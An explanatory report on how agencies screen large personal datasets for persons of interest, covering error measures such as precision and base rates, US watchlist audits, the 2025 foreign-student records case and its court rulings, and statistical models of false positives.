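# Screening large personal datasets for persons of interest: accuracy, the cost of errors and the harm to people wrongly flagged

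## How security screening of personal data works and how its errors are counted

Security screening of personal data is the automated checking of records on large numbers of people to pick out a few for closer attention. Border agencies, police forces, intelligence services and militaries all do it. A computer compares each record with something such as a list of names or a pattern of travel. If the record matches, the computer issues a flag, which means that the person deserves a closer look. A flagged person becomes a person of interest, someone an authority has singled out without having shown any wrongdoing. They may or may not be a target, meaning someone the system is meant to find, such as a person planning an attack or wanted on a warrant. Official statistics often call a flag a "hit", which makes it sound more conclusive than it is.

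### From records to action

Most of the records used in screening were created for purposes unrelated to security. Airlines, for example, create a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking to run their own business, and governments then require them to hand it over. One of the widest collections feeds the Automated Targeting System of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), the system uses bookings, visa applications, border crossings, criminal histories, warrants and data from commercial brokers. Addenda up to 2022 cover financial reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, commercial licence-plate readings and information from electronic devices. Security screening also uses telephone and other communications records. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR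 Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* traces US demand for communications, financial and travel data to the redesign of counter-terrorism policy after September 2001.

Agencies screen by machine because they have far more records than their staff can read. CBP officers handled about 431 million border crossings in fiscal year 2005, according to *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The FBI had the same problem with video after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. An FBI adviser quoted in Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* traced the bureau's present tools to that investigation, and analysis that once took nearly a year now takes about two days. This sorting is called triage, a medical term for deciding whom to look at first when staff cannot look at everyone. Somebody still has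 to examine each flag, so a system that issues too many wrong flags uses up the time it was supposed to save.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out the usual stages of screening for airline passenger data. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares it with police databases or with criteria set in advance. A person must review each match individually before the unit may pass the case to the police or another authority, which decides whether to act. The unit may also analyse the data to write new criteria for later screening. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it as placing important limits on data processing, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025).

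Acting on a flag can mean a second look at a suitcase, an hour of questions, a refused boarding pass or an arrest, and the same flag may lead to any of them depending on who receives it.

### Four ways of flagging

An agency uses a watchlist, a stored list of people that a computer checks against other records, to look for people it already knows about. CBP's system checks travellers against the government's consolidated list of known and suspected terrorists, and against outstanding warrants. Agencies usually set the matching software loosely enough to catch misspelt names. GAO explained that looser matching misses fewer listed people but stops more unlisted ones. Even accurate matching cannot identify a target whom nobody has listed.

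Fixed pattern rules are meant to fill that gap. Someone writes a condition in advance, and the system flags every record that meets it. DHS says CBP's rules are based on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. They can single out a traveller with no previous connection to law enforcement. The system scores cargo but not travellers, who either match a rule or do not. The European directive allows such rules if they are "targeted, proportionate and specific", and forbids basing them on race, religion, political opinions, health and several other characteristics.

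Statistical scoring gives each person a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. A model, usually fitted to past cases, estimates how likely someone is to do something, and the agency chooses a threshold above which it looks more closely. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the "Hurricane Score" used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The score estimates how likely a non-citizen ICE is monitoring outside detention is to fail to comply with check-in requirements, and officers may consider it when deciding how closely to supervise that person.

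Outsiders cannot always tell whether a screening system uses rules or scores. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes an Associated Press investigation of a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans licence-plate readings, marks vehicles as "suspicious" from their driving patterns and flags them for a stop. Anyone judging such a programme needs to know whether an officer wrote the pattern or software derived it from data. An outsider can read and dispute a written rule, but a derived one may need statistical testing before anyone knows what it responds to.

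The newest screening method uses large language models, software trained on huge bodies of text, to read what people have written. ICE has run tips from its web form through one since May 2025, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's 2025 AI inventory. The model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever the original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The department says this is meant to reduce the time staff spend reviewing and sorting tips by hand. Another entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, covers a tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can build "enforcement leads". *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists summarising asylum interviews among the uses of AI that Britain's Home Office has tried or adopted.

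Tools like these change what a human reader sees first and how it is worded, but they may never label a person as suspicious. This makes their errors harder to count. If the model files an urgent tip under a routine heading, the effect is like missing a target, but no miss is recorded.

Agencies also combine automated searches with manual checks, and sometimes start using a tool before testing is finished. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* describes a CBP tool that searches online material and gives analysts possible matches to check by hand. The inventory lists January 2025 as the tool's operational date and its pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as still in progress.

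### Counting the errors

Under any screening method, each person falls into one of four groups: targets the system flags (correct flags), targets it passes (false negatives), non-targets it flags (false positives) and non-targets it passes (correct passes). People sometimes call a false positive a "false flag". This use of the term is unrelated to the deceptive military or political operations of the same name.

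Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 are targets. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 40 (correct flags) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Non-targets | 90 (false positives) | 9,860 (correct passes) | 9,950 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

Three measures follow, and they differ in what goes underneath the fraction.

- Sensitivity is the share of targets that the system flags: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%.
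- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags: 90 ÷ 9,950, or about 0.9%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets: 40 ÷ 130, or about 31%.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. The two are easy to confuse, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. In the table, 90 of the 130 flags (69%) are wrong, although the false positive rate is only 0.9%. An officer who receives a flag should use precision to judge how likely it is to be correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of targets among the people screened, and it falls as targets become rarer even if the software's error rates stay the same.

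The claim that this system is "99% accurate" is ambiguous because the figure could refer to different groups of people. The system sorts 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly (40 targets and 9,860 non-targets), and it passes 99% of non-targets, after rounding. But a reader might think that it catches 99% of targets, when it catches 80%, or that 99% of the people it flags are targets, when 31% are. The share of people sorted correctly is nearly worthless as a measure here, because a system that never flagged anybody would sort 9,950 people correctly and so be 99.5% accurate.

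A real agency knows only part of this table. It can investigate its 130 flags and learn how many were right, but the 10 missed targets remain unidentified among the 9,870 people nobody examined. Developers sometimes test a model on known offenders instead. Seifert (2008) noted in *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, a report for the US Congress, that success with known terrorists may confirm the profile without showing that the model would find a suspect who does not fit it.

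### The wrong person and the wrong judgement

False positives come in two kinds. In a wrong-person error, the system mistakes one person's record for another's, as when a traveller shares a name with someone on a watchlist. In a wrong-judgement error, the system identifies the person correctly but the suspicion is mistaken, as when a harmless traveller is on the watchlist or made a trip that matched a rule.

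These errors have different causes and need different remedies. Better identifying data, such as a date of birth, will distinguish two people with the same name. It does not help a person who should never have been on the list, and may make matters worse, because the system will stop that person more consistently. To correct that error, someone has to re-examine the grounds for suspicion and delete the entry.

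In the United States, GAO distinguished "misidentified" people, who merely resembled an entry on the terrorist watchlist, from "mistakenly listed" ones. Most complaints came from misidentified people, whose names the government could not remove because they were not on the list. Agencies could instead speed up their screening, for example by keeping a second list of cleared people for airlines to consult. The Terrorist Screening Center, which maintains the watchlist, finished handling 112 referred complaints in 2005 and removed 31 mistakenly listed people. That is more than a quarter of the cases, but they involved only people who complained and whose complaints reached the center, so the share is weak evidence of the error rate of the whole list.

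A better-known finding from the same audit is that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches agencies sent the center between December 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. Precision would be below 50% if the count included the unknown number of mismatches that agencies had already cleared themselves. The other half were people who really were on the list, but they were not necessarily all targets.

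### Airline prescreening and the programmes after 2001

Computerised screening of American air passengers began in the 1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration paid for a prototype at Northwest Airlines, and by 1998 most US carriers were using the resulting Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS). It ran inside each airline's reservation system and checked itineraries against a set of rules and names against a government list of known or suspected terrorists. On the morning of 11 September 2001 CAPPS correctly selected several of the hijackers, but at that time selection led only to extra screening of checked bags, which did not stop them. One of the selected men had checked no bags.

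The attacks led the government to plan a much more ambitious successor, CAPPS II, which GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) describes. Commercial data companies would return a score for how confident they were that a passenger's name, address, telephone number and date of birth were authentic. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would then use government databases, some of them classified, to rate the passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers rated unacceptable would not get a boarding pass, and the police would be called. The identity score addressed wrong-person errors, while the risk rating was a judgement about the passenger, so a passenger could pass one and fail the other.

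TSA officials estimated that the old system sent 15% of passengers to extra screening and expected the new one to send 1 to 3%. These percentages don't measure how many passengers were flagged correctly. TSA's accuracy goal was for police action to confirm 80% of its referrals to law enforcement, which is a precision target. It had no measure for false negatives. TSA wanted 1.5 million passenger records for testing but had only 32 simulated ones, built from the itineraries of staff and contractors who volunteered. A senior official told GAO that the agency had no indication of how accurate the government databases were.

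Opposition also helped end CAPPS II, which TSA cancelled in August 2004. Airlines withheld their data because they feared publicity, campaigners called for a boycott of Delta over its part in the tests, and the European Union objected to the use of its citizens' records. The replacement, Secure Flight, as TSA proposed it in 2007, would still match passengers against the watchlist but would not use commercial data or risk scores.

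A Pentagon research project called Total Information Awareness, which aimed to search vast quantities of data for patterns suggesting terrorist activity, had a worse public reception. Seifert writes that its director, John Poindexter, known for his alleged part in the Iran-contra scandal, and its logo, an all-seeing eye above the globe, added to the hostility. Congress barred funding for the project as a whole in September 2003 but let unspecified parts of it continue within the classified budget.

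The MATRIX programme (Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange) began with Seisint, a Florida data firm. Within days of the September 2001 attacks, Seisint scored people on a mixture of personal, credit and investigative data that included ethnicity, and gave federal and state agencies a list of 120,000 names with a high "terrorist factor". The company later claimed that several arrests followed within a week and "scores" of others later. Even 200 arrests would amount to one name in 600, and an arrest does not prove terrorism. The scoring feature was reportedly dropped before the programme became a pilot that let police search billions of combined public records. As many as 16 states joined or seriously considered joining. Many withdrew, citing cost, privacy law and duplication, and four remained when the pilot ended in April 2005. By then the police were using the search tool mostly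 for ordinary crime. Fraud made up 22.6% of the cases and robbery 18.8%, while terrorism and national security together made up 2.6%.

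## Defining who is sought and what a flag means

Whether the MATRIX search tool worked depends on whether its job was to find terrorists or to help with ordinary crime. Nobody can judge a flag right or wrong until someone has defined whom the system should find, and that definition determines much of the error before any software runs.

### Past facts, present status and predicted acts

The simplest targets are people with some fact already on record, such as an outstanding warrant, because a court either has issued the warrant or hasn't. The flag can still be wrong if two people share a name or a clerk never deleted a withdrawn warrant, but a few phone calls will normally show whether it is.

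A person's current status can be hard to establish. A foreign student in the United States, for example, needs a visa to enter the country and a separate student status to stay there. Someone whose visa has expired may therefore be there legally, and a rule that flagged every expired visa would flag many people who have done nothing wrong.

Other people are sought for what they might do, such as carry out an attack. When the system flags them, there is no fact to check yet. If police question a man and no attack follows, they can't tell whether they prevented one or bothered someone harmless, and confirmed attackers are too few for a statistical model to learn much from. So agencies usually screen for a proxy, something they do have on file, such as a past arrest, and hope that it is linked to the danger. Even if the computer works perfectly, the system will flag harmless people who match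 the proxy and miss dangerous people who don't.

The agency must also decide how much evidence it needs before it lists somebody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lists 1,000 people on evidence that gives each a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. About 200 of them are dangerous. Even perfect matching software, which flags every listed person and nobody else, would produce about 800 false positives. These would all be wrong-judgement errors, so improving the software could not raise precision above about 20%. An agency might reasonably accept that if missing one of the 200 would be a catastrophe and each of the other 800 would lose only ten minutes. But the officer who receives a flag needs to know that the person has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous.

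### The US terrorist watchlist

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that oversees the government's counter-terrorism work, reported on the terrorist watchlist on 23 January 2025. It counted more than one million people on the list, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The article's writers had already criticised the list in a 2023 report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, so their judgements should be read with that in mind, but the figures come from the board.

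The list grew from about 120,000 people at its launch in December 2003 to 1.16 million in 2017, according to CBS News (2023). The broadcaster's own investigation put it at about two million by the end of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the board's count. One possible explanation is that one figure counts names and the other counts people, since one person may have several names on file.

Government policy requires "reasonable suspicion" before an agency lists someone. American police need the same level of suspicion to stop a person in the street, and more to make an arrest. The board's critics write that the bar is lower still in practice, because a nominator need only think that someone might meet the criteria, even if the person probably does not. Race, religion and national origin may count towards a nomination if they are not the sole ground, so on the critics' reading one other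 factor would be enough. Russ Travers, a former intelligence official who helped create the list, told CBS News that a listing means some department or agency thinks the person needs a closer look, and "doesn't mean they're a terrorist".

That claim is modest, so a low standard of evidence suits it. But agencies share the list widely, and police use it in investigations as well as in screening. Just Security describes prolonged encounters with police among the consequences of being listed, and several people have alleged that banks froze their accounts. A bank clerk or a patrol officer is unlikely to know how little evidence may support the entry.

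Federal agencies, including the FBI, nominate people for the terrorist watchlist. In *The Terrorist Watchlist*, a brief for the US Congress, Sacco notes that "nomination" covers any proposed change to a record, including a deletion or a downgrade. The total number of nominations is therefore not the number of new suspects.

The government seems to do less well at maintaining the list than at adding to it. The board confirmed that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information", some of which may no longer be accurate. Although the government has long said that it reviews its records on Americans every year, the board wanted the council of agencies that sets the listing rules to write a procedure for periodic review, so that the Terrorist Screening Center would remove people whose listing is no longer justified. It also asked for a more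 active review of the records on Americans, covering the reliability of the original grounds and any "mitigating" information, which presumably means evidence that the person is not a threat. It wanted the government to test whether mitigating information, and a new kind of identifying data introduced in 2023, make the list more accurate. Agencies would not let the board publish details of either. The critics had also asked for a measure of whether the list is useful, and they say the board sidestepped the question.

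The board reports that about 40% of the people whom agencies first flag as possible matches turn out not to be the listed person, a little better than the half that GAO found for 2003 to 2006. It also reports that about a third of the 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 came off the list, though this again covers only people who complained, and some removals may reflect new information. At the 40% error rate, 60 of every 100 possible matches would be listed people, and if one listed person in five were dangerous, as in the invented list above, 12 of the 100 would be dangerous. The most important figure, the real share of dangerous people on the watchlist, is unknown.

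It isn't clear who will pursue the recommendations. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members within days of the report, which effectively shut the board down. In March 2025 GAO finished its own report on how Americans are nominated to the list and how they can seek redress, with a title that called for improvements. The public version, released in August, omits information the agencies considered sensitive, including how many Americans are on the list.

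### The 2009 audit and the "35 percent error rate"

Out-of-date watchlist entries are an old problem. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general audited the FBI's nominations to the terrorist watchlist. According to *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the watchlist, the auditors reviewed 68,669 listed identities and found that 24,000 were out of date. They examined some of the out-of-date records more closely and concluded that most of those did not belong on the list. One person had stayed on it for almost five years after the case was resolved, and two people on it were dead. More than 50,000 records included no explanation of why they were there, which made them impossible to remove.

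The audit is strong evidence that the FBI neglected its records, but it can't show how many innocent people were on the list. The campaigners' headline cited a 35% error rate, and their Washington director said the audit strongly suggested that "hundreds of thousands of people" were "being wrongly identified as terrorists". The arithmetic is correct, since 24,000 is 35% of 68,669, and the same share of the 1.1 million names then on the list is 385,000. But concluding that this many people were wronged requires assuming that the audited records were typical of the whole list, that every name was a separate person, and that an out-of-date record is always a false accusation. The last assumption is the weakest, because the FBI may have had good reason to suspect someone whom it later cleared.

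### The student records of 2025

The Student Criminal Alien Initiative is a much better-documented case, because a judge made an official explain it. In the spring of 2025 DHS compared the records of nearly every foreign student in the country with the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI index that police use across the United States. It was acting on a presidential order of January 2025 about antisemitism, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in the case of one of the students, Mansi Reddy Bushireddy. Nobody wrote down what the initiative was or whom it sought. Andre Watson, the senior DHS official whose staff did the work, said his staff came up with the name.

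Watson gave his account to Judge Ana Reyes on 29 April 2025, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, spent two to three weeks running the names through the index in batches.

| Stage | Students |
|---|---|
| Records compared with the index | just under 1.3 million |
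| First matches | over 16,000 |
| After a first cut | 13,900 |
| Referred to the State Department after identity checks | just over 6,400 |
| Valid visas that the State Department revoked | over 3,000 |

The last big reduction came from checking that the student was the person in the index. Watson did not explain the first reduction, but *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, attributes the whole fall from 16,000 to 6,400 to false matches. If so, about 60% of the first matches were to the wrong person, and staff caught nearly all of these errors. A later quality check found 23 more. If this check covered all the referrals, more than 99% of the matches on the final list were to the right person.

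However, Watson agreed with the judge that the index includes people who were arrested but never tried, people ticketed for reckless driving but not charged, and missing persons. According to AIP, it can also include crime victims. When Judge Reyes suggested that it would be wrong to act on someone's presence in the index alone, Watson said this was fair, but that his staff had carried out a "case-by-case review", sorting the matches by charge and case outcome before sending them on in spreadsheets.

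The emails in the court file make it hard to see where a review of each case would have fitted. At 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students. An official there replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, having split the list into students with valid visas and students without. The official asked how ICE wanted to prioritise revoking the visas of the first group, and asked ICE to terminate the second group's records in SEVIS, the database that tracks foreign students. Fifteen minutes later, an ICE division chief ordered the termination of the records of everyone on both lists.

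Watson maintained that his staff had reviewed the criminal history in every record, but accepted that many of the students whose records ICE terminated, possibly thousands, were in the country legally. AIP concluded that it was unclear whether the review at either department had spared anyone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted an ICE witness from a later hearing, who said that the student programme had itself initiated about six terminations in 2024. The witness said that DHS had normally stepped in only in emergencies, such as when a school reported that a student was threatening to kill a teacher, and estimated that there were about 5,500 terminations between January and early May 2025.

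### Right person, wrong judgement

Most of the students who sued had had only minor contact with the police. Akshar Patel was about to finish a degree in information systems when ICE terminated his record over a reckless-driving citation. The case had been dismissed, and he had disclosed it to the government at least twice. Bushireddy had faced a misdemeanour shoplifting charge, which the authorities dropped after she took an awareness course and did community service. A third student had driven erratically because of bipolar disorder that had not yet been diagnosed. A fourth had been arrested over a traffic matter but never charged. Two months before his first child was due, he learned that his record was gone.

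In each case the software and the staff identified the right person but misjudged what the match established. Under federal rules, students lose status for a crime only if they are convicted of a violent offence that carries more than a year in prison. They can also lose it for working without permission or giving DHS false information. An entry in the index establishes none of these things. It shows that someone put a name into a police database, for reasons that range from murder to going missing. The evidence that cleared Bushireddy was in her own row of the spreadsheet, where her charge was marked "DISMISSED".

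Another student, Manoj Mashatti, had been arrested for drink-driving. The government told the court that the outcome of his case was "unknown" at the time of the match, although the case had been dismissed and his probation had ended early. A reviewer who reads "unknown" has a reason to look the case up, but in this system the label made no difference.

These students may not be typical. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia remarked that only those who could afford a lawsuit had brought one, and Watson did not break down the 6,400 by seriousness. Some of the 6,400 may well have had convictions that met the rules, but ICE did not use the rules to pick them out.

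Government lawyers defended the initiative partly by arguing that termination in SEVIS was an investigative "red flag", meaning that a university or an agency should look into the student. On that account, Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. But ICE had entered "failure to maintain status" on his record as the reason for the termination, and DHS told students in that position on its public website to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The government's lawyer conceded that the reason entered was not the right description and guessed that someone had picked it as a catch-all. He also acknowledged that some universities had told students they could not attend classes. Judge Reyes observed that ICE could have written to the universities and asked them to check on the students.

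### The reversal and the rulings

Patel's lawyer said there were about 60 lawsuits around the country by the day of the hearing. He said he had about 125 clients himself and knew of none who had received any warning. Judges issued emergency orders, and ICE restored every record it had terminated under the initiative. It also adopted a new policy on terminations on 26 April. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a case summary by Chen (2025), reports that in May the court at first denied Bushireddy her main remedy, a preliminary injunction. The court thought the termination was probably unlawful, but ICE had restored her record and given sworn assurances, so she could no longer show irreparable harm.

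The final judgments, however, favored the plaintiffs. On 27 February 2026 the court in Washington held that the termination of Patel's record was arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision without an adequate reason, as New India Abroad reported in *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student's status*. Bushireddy won on 18 March, and the judge barred the government from terminating her record again for any reason outside the statute and regulations. Mashatti won on 9 July.

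In South Dakota, the government dropped an appeal in October 2025, and the trial court refused in January to treat the case as over because the record had been restored, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Saxena v. Noem*. In June, a federal court in the state ruled for an Indian postdoctoral researcher with a dismissed drink-driving charge and a traffic violation, because officials could not name a regulation that allowed the termination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

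The government's main argument was that the cases were moot because it had restored the records and changed its policy. Courts across the country rejected this almost unanimously, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). They did so partly because the new policy did not fix the definition. It lets ICE terminate a record on "objective evidence" that a student is no longer complying with the terms of his or her status, but does not specify whether an arrest is enough. The government also argued that the only proper route was the Privacy Act, which lets people challenge inaccurate federal records, but Mashatti, as an Indian citizen, had no right to use it.

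Restoring the students' records did not restore their visas. When Bushireddy's case was decided, the State Department had apparently reversed none of its revocations, so students with valid status could stay but could not count on getting back in if they went home. Their records also permanently show the termination and its reversal. The judge in Bushireddy's case wrote that no court could review the State Department's decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reported that two days later Judge Patti Saris in Boston rejected the argument that courts could not review the mass revocations and allowed a higher-education group's challenge to them to proceed.

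## How many flags will be false before screening begins

An agency can estimate how many matches will be wrong before it screens anybody. It needs the base rate (how common targets are), the system's sensitivity and its false positive rate, which together let it calculate precision, the share of matches that are correct. When DHS ran the records of 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI index in 2025, its staff learned how many matches were wrong by working through them.

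### Bayes' rule

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The evidence here is the flag. Multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity gives the share of the population who are targets and receive a flag. Multiplying the share of non-targets by the false positive rate gives the share who are not targets but receive one anyway. Precision is the flagged targets divided by everyone flagged:

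precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are targets. Its system flags 90% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false positives, so the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 0.9%.

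A flag raises the chance that a person is a target from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, but a flagged person is still almost certainly not a target. People who take a false positive rate of 0.1% to mean that a flagged person is 99.9% likely to be a target commit the base rate fallacy, because they ignore how rare targets are.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the example at a time.

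| Change | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity of 45% | 45 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| False positive rate of 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 targets | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 targets | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
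| 10,000 targets | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

Better sensitivity barely improves precision when a system already catches 90 of 100 targets, because it can add at most ten correct flags. Catching those ten may still matter a great deal, since each could be a bomber. The false positive rate and the base rate can be improved much more, and a tenfold improvement in either has the same effect on precision. Engineers can work on lowering the false positive rate, and an agency can raise the base rate by screening a group in which targets are more common.

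The base rate is often the least certain of the three inputs, especially when the targets are people who might do something in future, but it barely affects the number of false positives. This system would flag about 10,000 harmless people whether the country contained 100 targets or none, so the agency can forecast most of its workload from the population size and the false positive rate.

A false positive rate of 0.1% may be too low. If about 60% of the 16,000 first matches in the student case were to the wrong person, wrong-person errors alone affected about 0.7% of students. At that rate, screening 10 million people would produce about 70,000 false positives.

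Precision figures from a laboratory need particular care because test sets can contain a far larger share of targets than the population being screened. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, examined software that detects intruders on computer networks, a field that has had this problem for decades. One test set in that field consisted of 40% attacks. On a test set with 40% targets, the system in the example would have a precision of 99.8%, with the same error rates that give it 0.9% in the country at large. Erbacher also estimated the workload on a real network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.37%, close to the best that researchers report, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift just to look at the false alarms.

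### Matching any 15 of 1,000 attributes

A designer can try to lower the false positive rate by requiring several suspicious attributes before the system flags anyone, but some innocent people may still match enough of them by coincidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) tests this approach with an imaginary system that holds 1,000 yes-or-no attributes on each person, such as whether they were at a location where a crime took place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute by coincidence, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

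The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵. That figure is correct but irrelevant, because the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15.

The useful place to start is the number of matches an ordinary person has. With 1,000 attributes and a 0.5% chance on each, an innocent person matches five on average. The actual number varies from person to person, and it closely follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly j matches is

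e^(−λ) × λ^j ÷ j!

where λ (lambda) is the average number of matches, e is about 2.718 and j! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to j. With λ at 5, adding up the chances of 15 matches, 16 matches and every higher number gives 0.0226%. In a city of one million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

So the rule requires only three times the normal number of coincidences, even though it sounds as if it could never go wrong. It would wrongly flag about 2,260 of the 10 million people in the earlier example. If it also caught 90 of the 100 targets, which is a generous guess, precision would be just under 4%.

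A DNA database search is very unlikely to flag an innocent person by chance. Police compare a crime-scene profile with each stored profile at the same fixed set of markers, and the chance that an innocent person matches is around 1 in 10¹² or smaller. Pollanen points out that the expected number of chance matches in a database of a million people is therefore about one-millionth, so a match remains strong evidence even when police find it by searching the database.

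### When an agency holds more data on some people

Suppose the agency sets a stricter threshold of 20 matches. With an average of five chance matches per person, the system wrongly flags about 0.35 people per million. If the agency then doubles the data it holds, from 1,000 attributes to 2,000, an innocent person has ten chance matches on average, and the system wrongly flags about 3,450 people per million. False positives rise about ten-thousandfold because the threshold of 20 is now only twice the average instead of four times.

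This can happen without anyone loosening the rule. Pollanen gives the example of a border system that starts with 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least five. An innocent traveller has a 1% chance of matching each attribute, and the system's data grows by half every year. After about four years, an innocent traveller matches five attributes on average, and the system flags more than half of innocent travellers. Pollanen treats the system as reliable until about then, but by the same formula it would wrongly flag almost 0.4% of travellers on its first day.

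When the same amount of data is held on everyone, the paper's model does not support its claim that no change to the threshold can prevent failure beyond a certain scale. After the doubling, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 matches would cut false positives to about 0.25 per million, fewer than before the doubling. The agency would then miss targets with 20 to 29 matches, although the extra data might push some of them over the new threshold.

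Raising the threshold works much less well when the amount of data differs from person to person. If two equally innocent people have 1,000 and 2,000 attributes on file, the second is about ten thousand times as likely to be flagged at a threshold of 20. This can happen without anyone treating them differently, because the second person may simply travel more or live where the police record more.

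A less extreme example from Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent residents. The system holds 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three. A resident has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the chance of each match produces a more than twentyfold difference in false positives.

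A higher threshold for the heavily watched neighbourhood would even out the false positives, but the system would then need more evidence to flag a real target there. Pollanen concludes that only collecting data equally would solve the problem. Without that, an agency could still work out how many chance matches to expect for each person and compare the actual number with the expected one.

A mock screening system that Pollanen built from American census records shows the same effect in real data. It covered 30,162 people and used 15 ordinary attributes, such as being self-employed or having a graduate degree. The average number of attributes a person matched varied by a factor of 2.5 between groups defined by race and sex. The system flagged the group with the most matches about four times as often as the group with the fewest at a threshold of three, and 30 times as often at a threshold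 of six. The attributes have nothing to do with crime, so the result is not evidence about any real screening system. But it shows that making a rule stricter can make its flags more unequal between groups.

More data on a group can also make each flag less reliable. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examined the tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. These tools often count factors such as past arrests and pending charges. If heavy policing gives harmless people in one district longer records, a long record there is weaker evidence of danger, even if both districts have the same share of future offenders. In one illustration, precision for the heavily policed group was one-sixth of that for the other. Pollanen assumes that real offenders have equally long records in both districts. If heavy policing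 lengthens their records too, the gap narrows.

### What the model leaves out

Pollanen's 2025 model treats each match as independent of the others, but in practice matches cluster. Someone who works next to a busy drug market, for example, will match many locations and many phone contacts. Clustering leaves the average number of matches unchanged but usually puts more people at the extremes, including the high counts that trigger flags. In the census data, the formula predicted that 3.7% of people would match six or more attributes, and 5.9% did. At a threshold of eight, the formula slightly overestimated the number. The model also assumes that people are independent of one another, but this matters less because the expected number of false positives is the same either way.

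The model also assumes that everyone is innocent. It estimates the number of false positives but not how many targets the system finds, so it cannot give the system's sensitivity or, by itself, its precision. To calculate these, an agency has to add an estimate of how many matches a target would have, which is guesswork for rare threats. Pollanen acknowledges that the predictions have not been checked against a working surveillance system, because agencies rarely release that data.

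### The case against mass screening for rare threats

Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that searching the population's records for patterns cannot find terrorists. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the paper.

They based part of their case on arithmetic, which they explained with a medical test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 Americans has a disease, and a test finds 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Testing all 300 million people would find 297,000 cases and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. The test's precision would be 9%, even though the disease is a hundred times as common as the targets in the 10-million example.

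They also doubted that anyone could write a good rule. Banks train fraud detectors on many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once every few years and each is different. Companies use this sort of prediction for advertising and are wrong more than 90% of the time, but a wasted letter costs them about a dollar.

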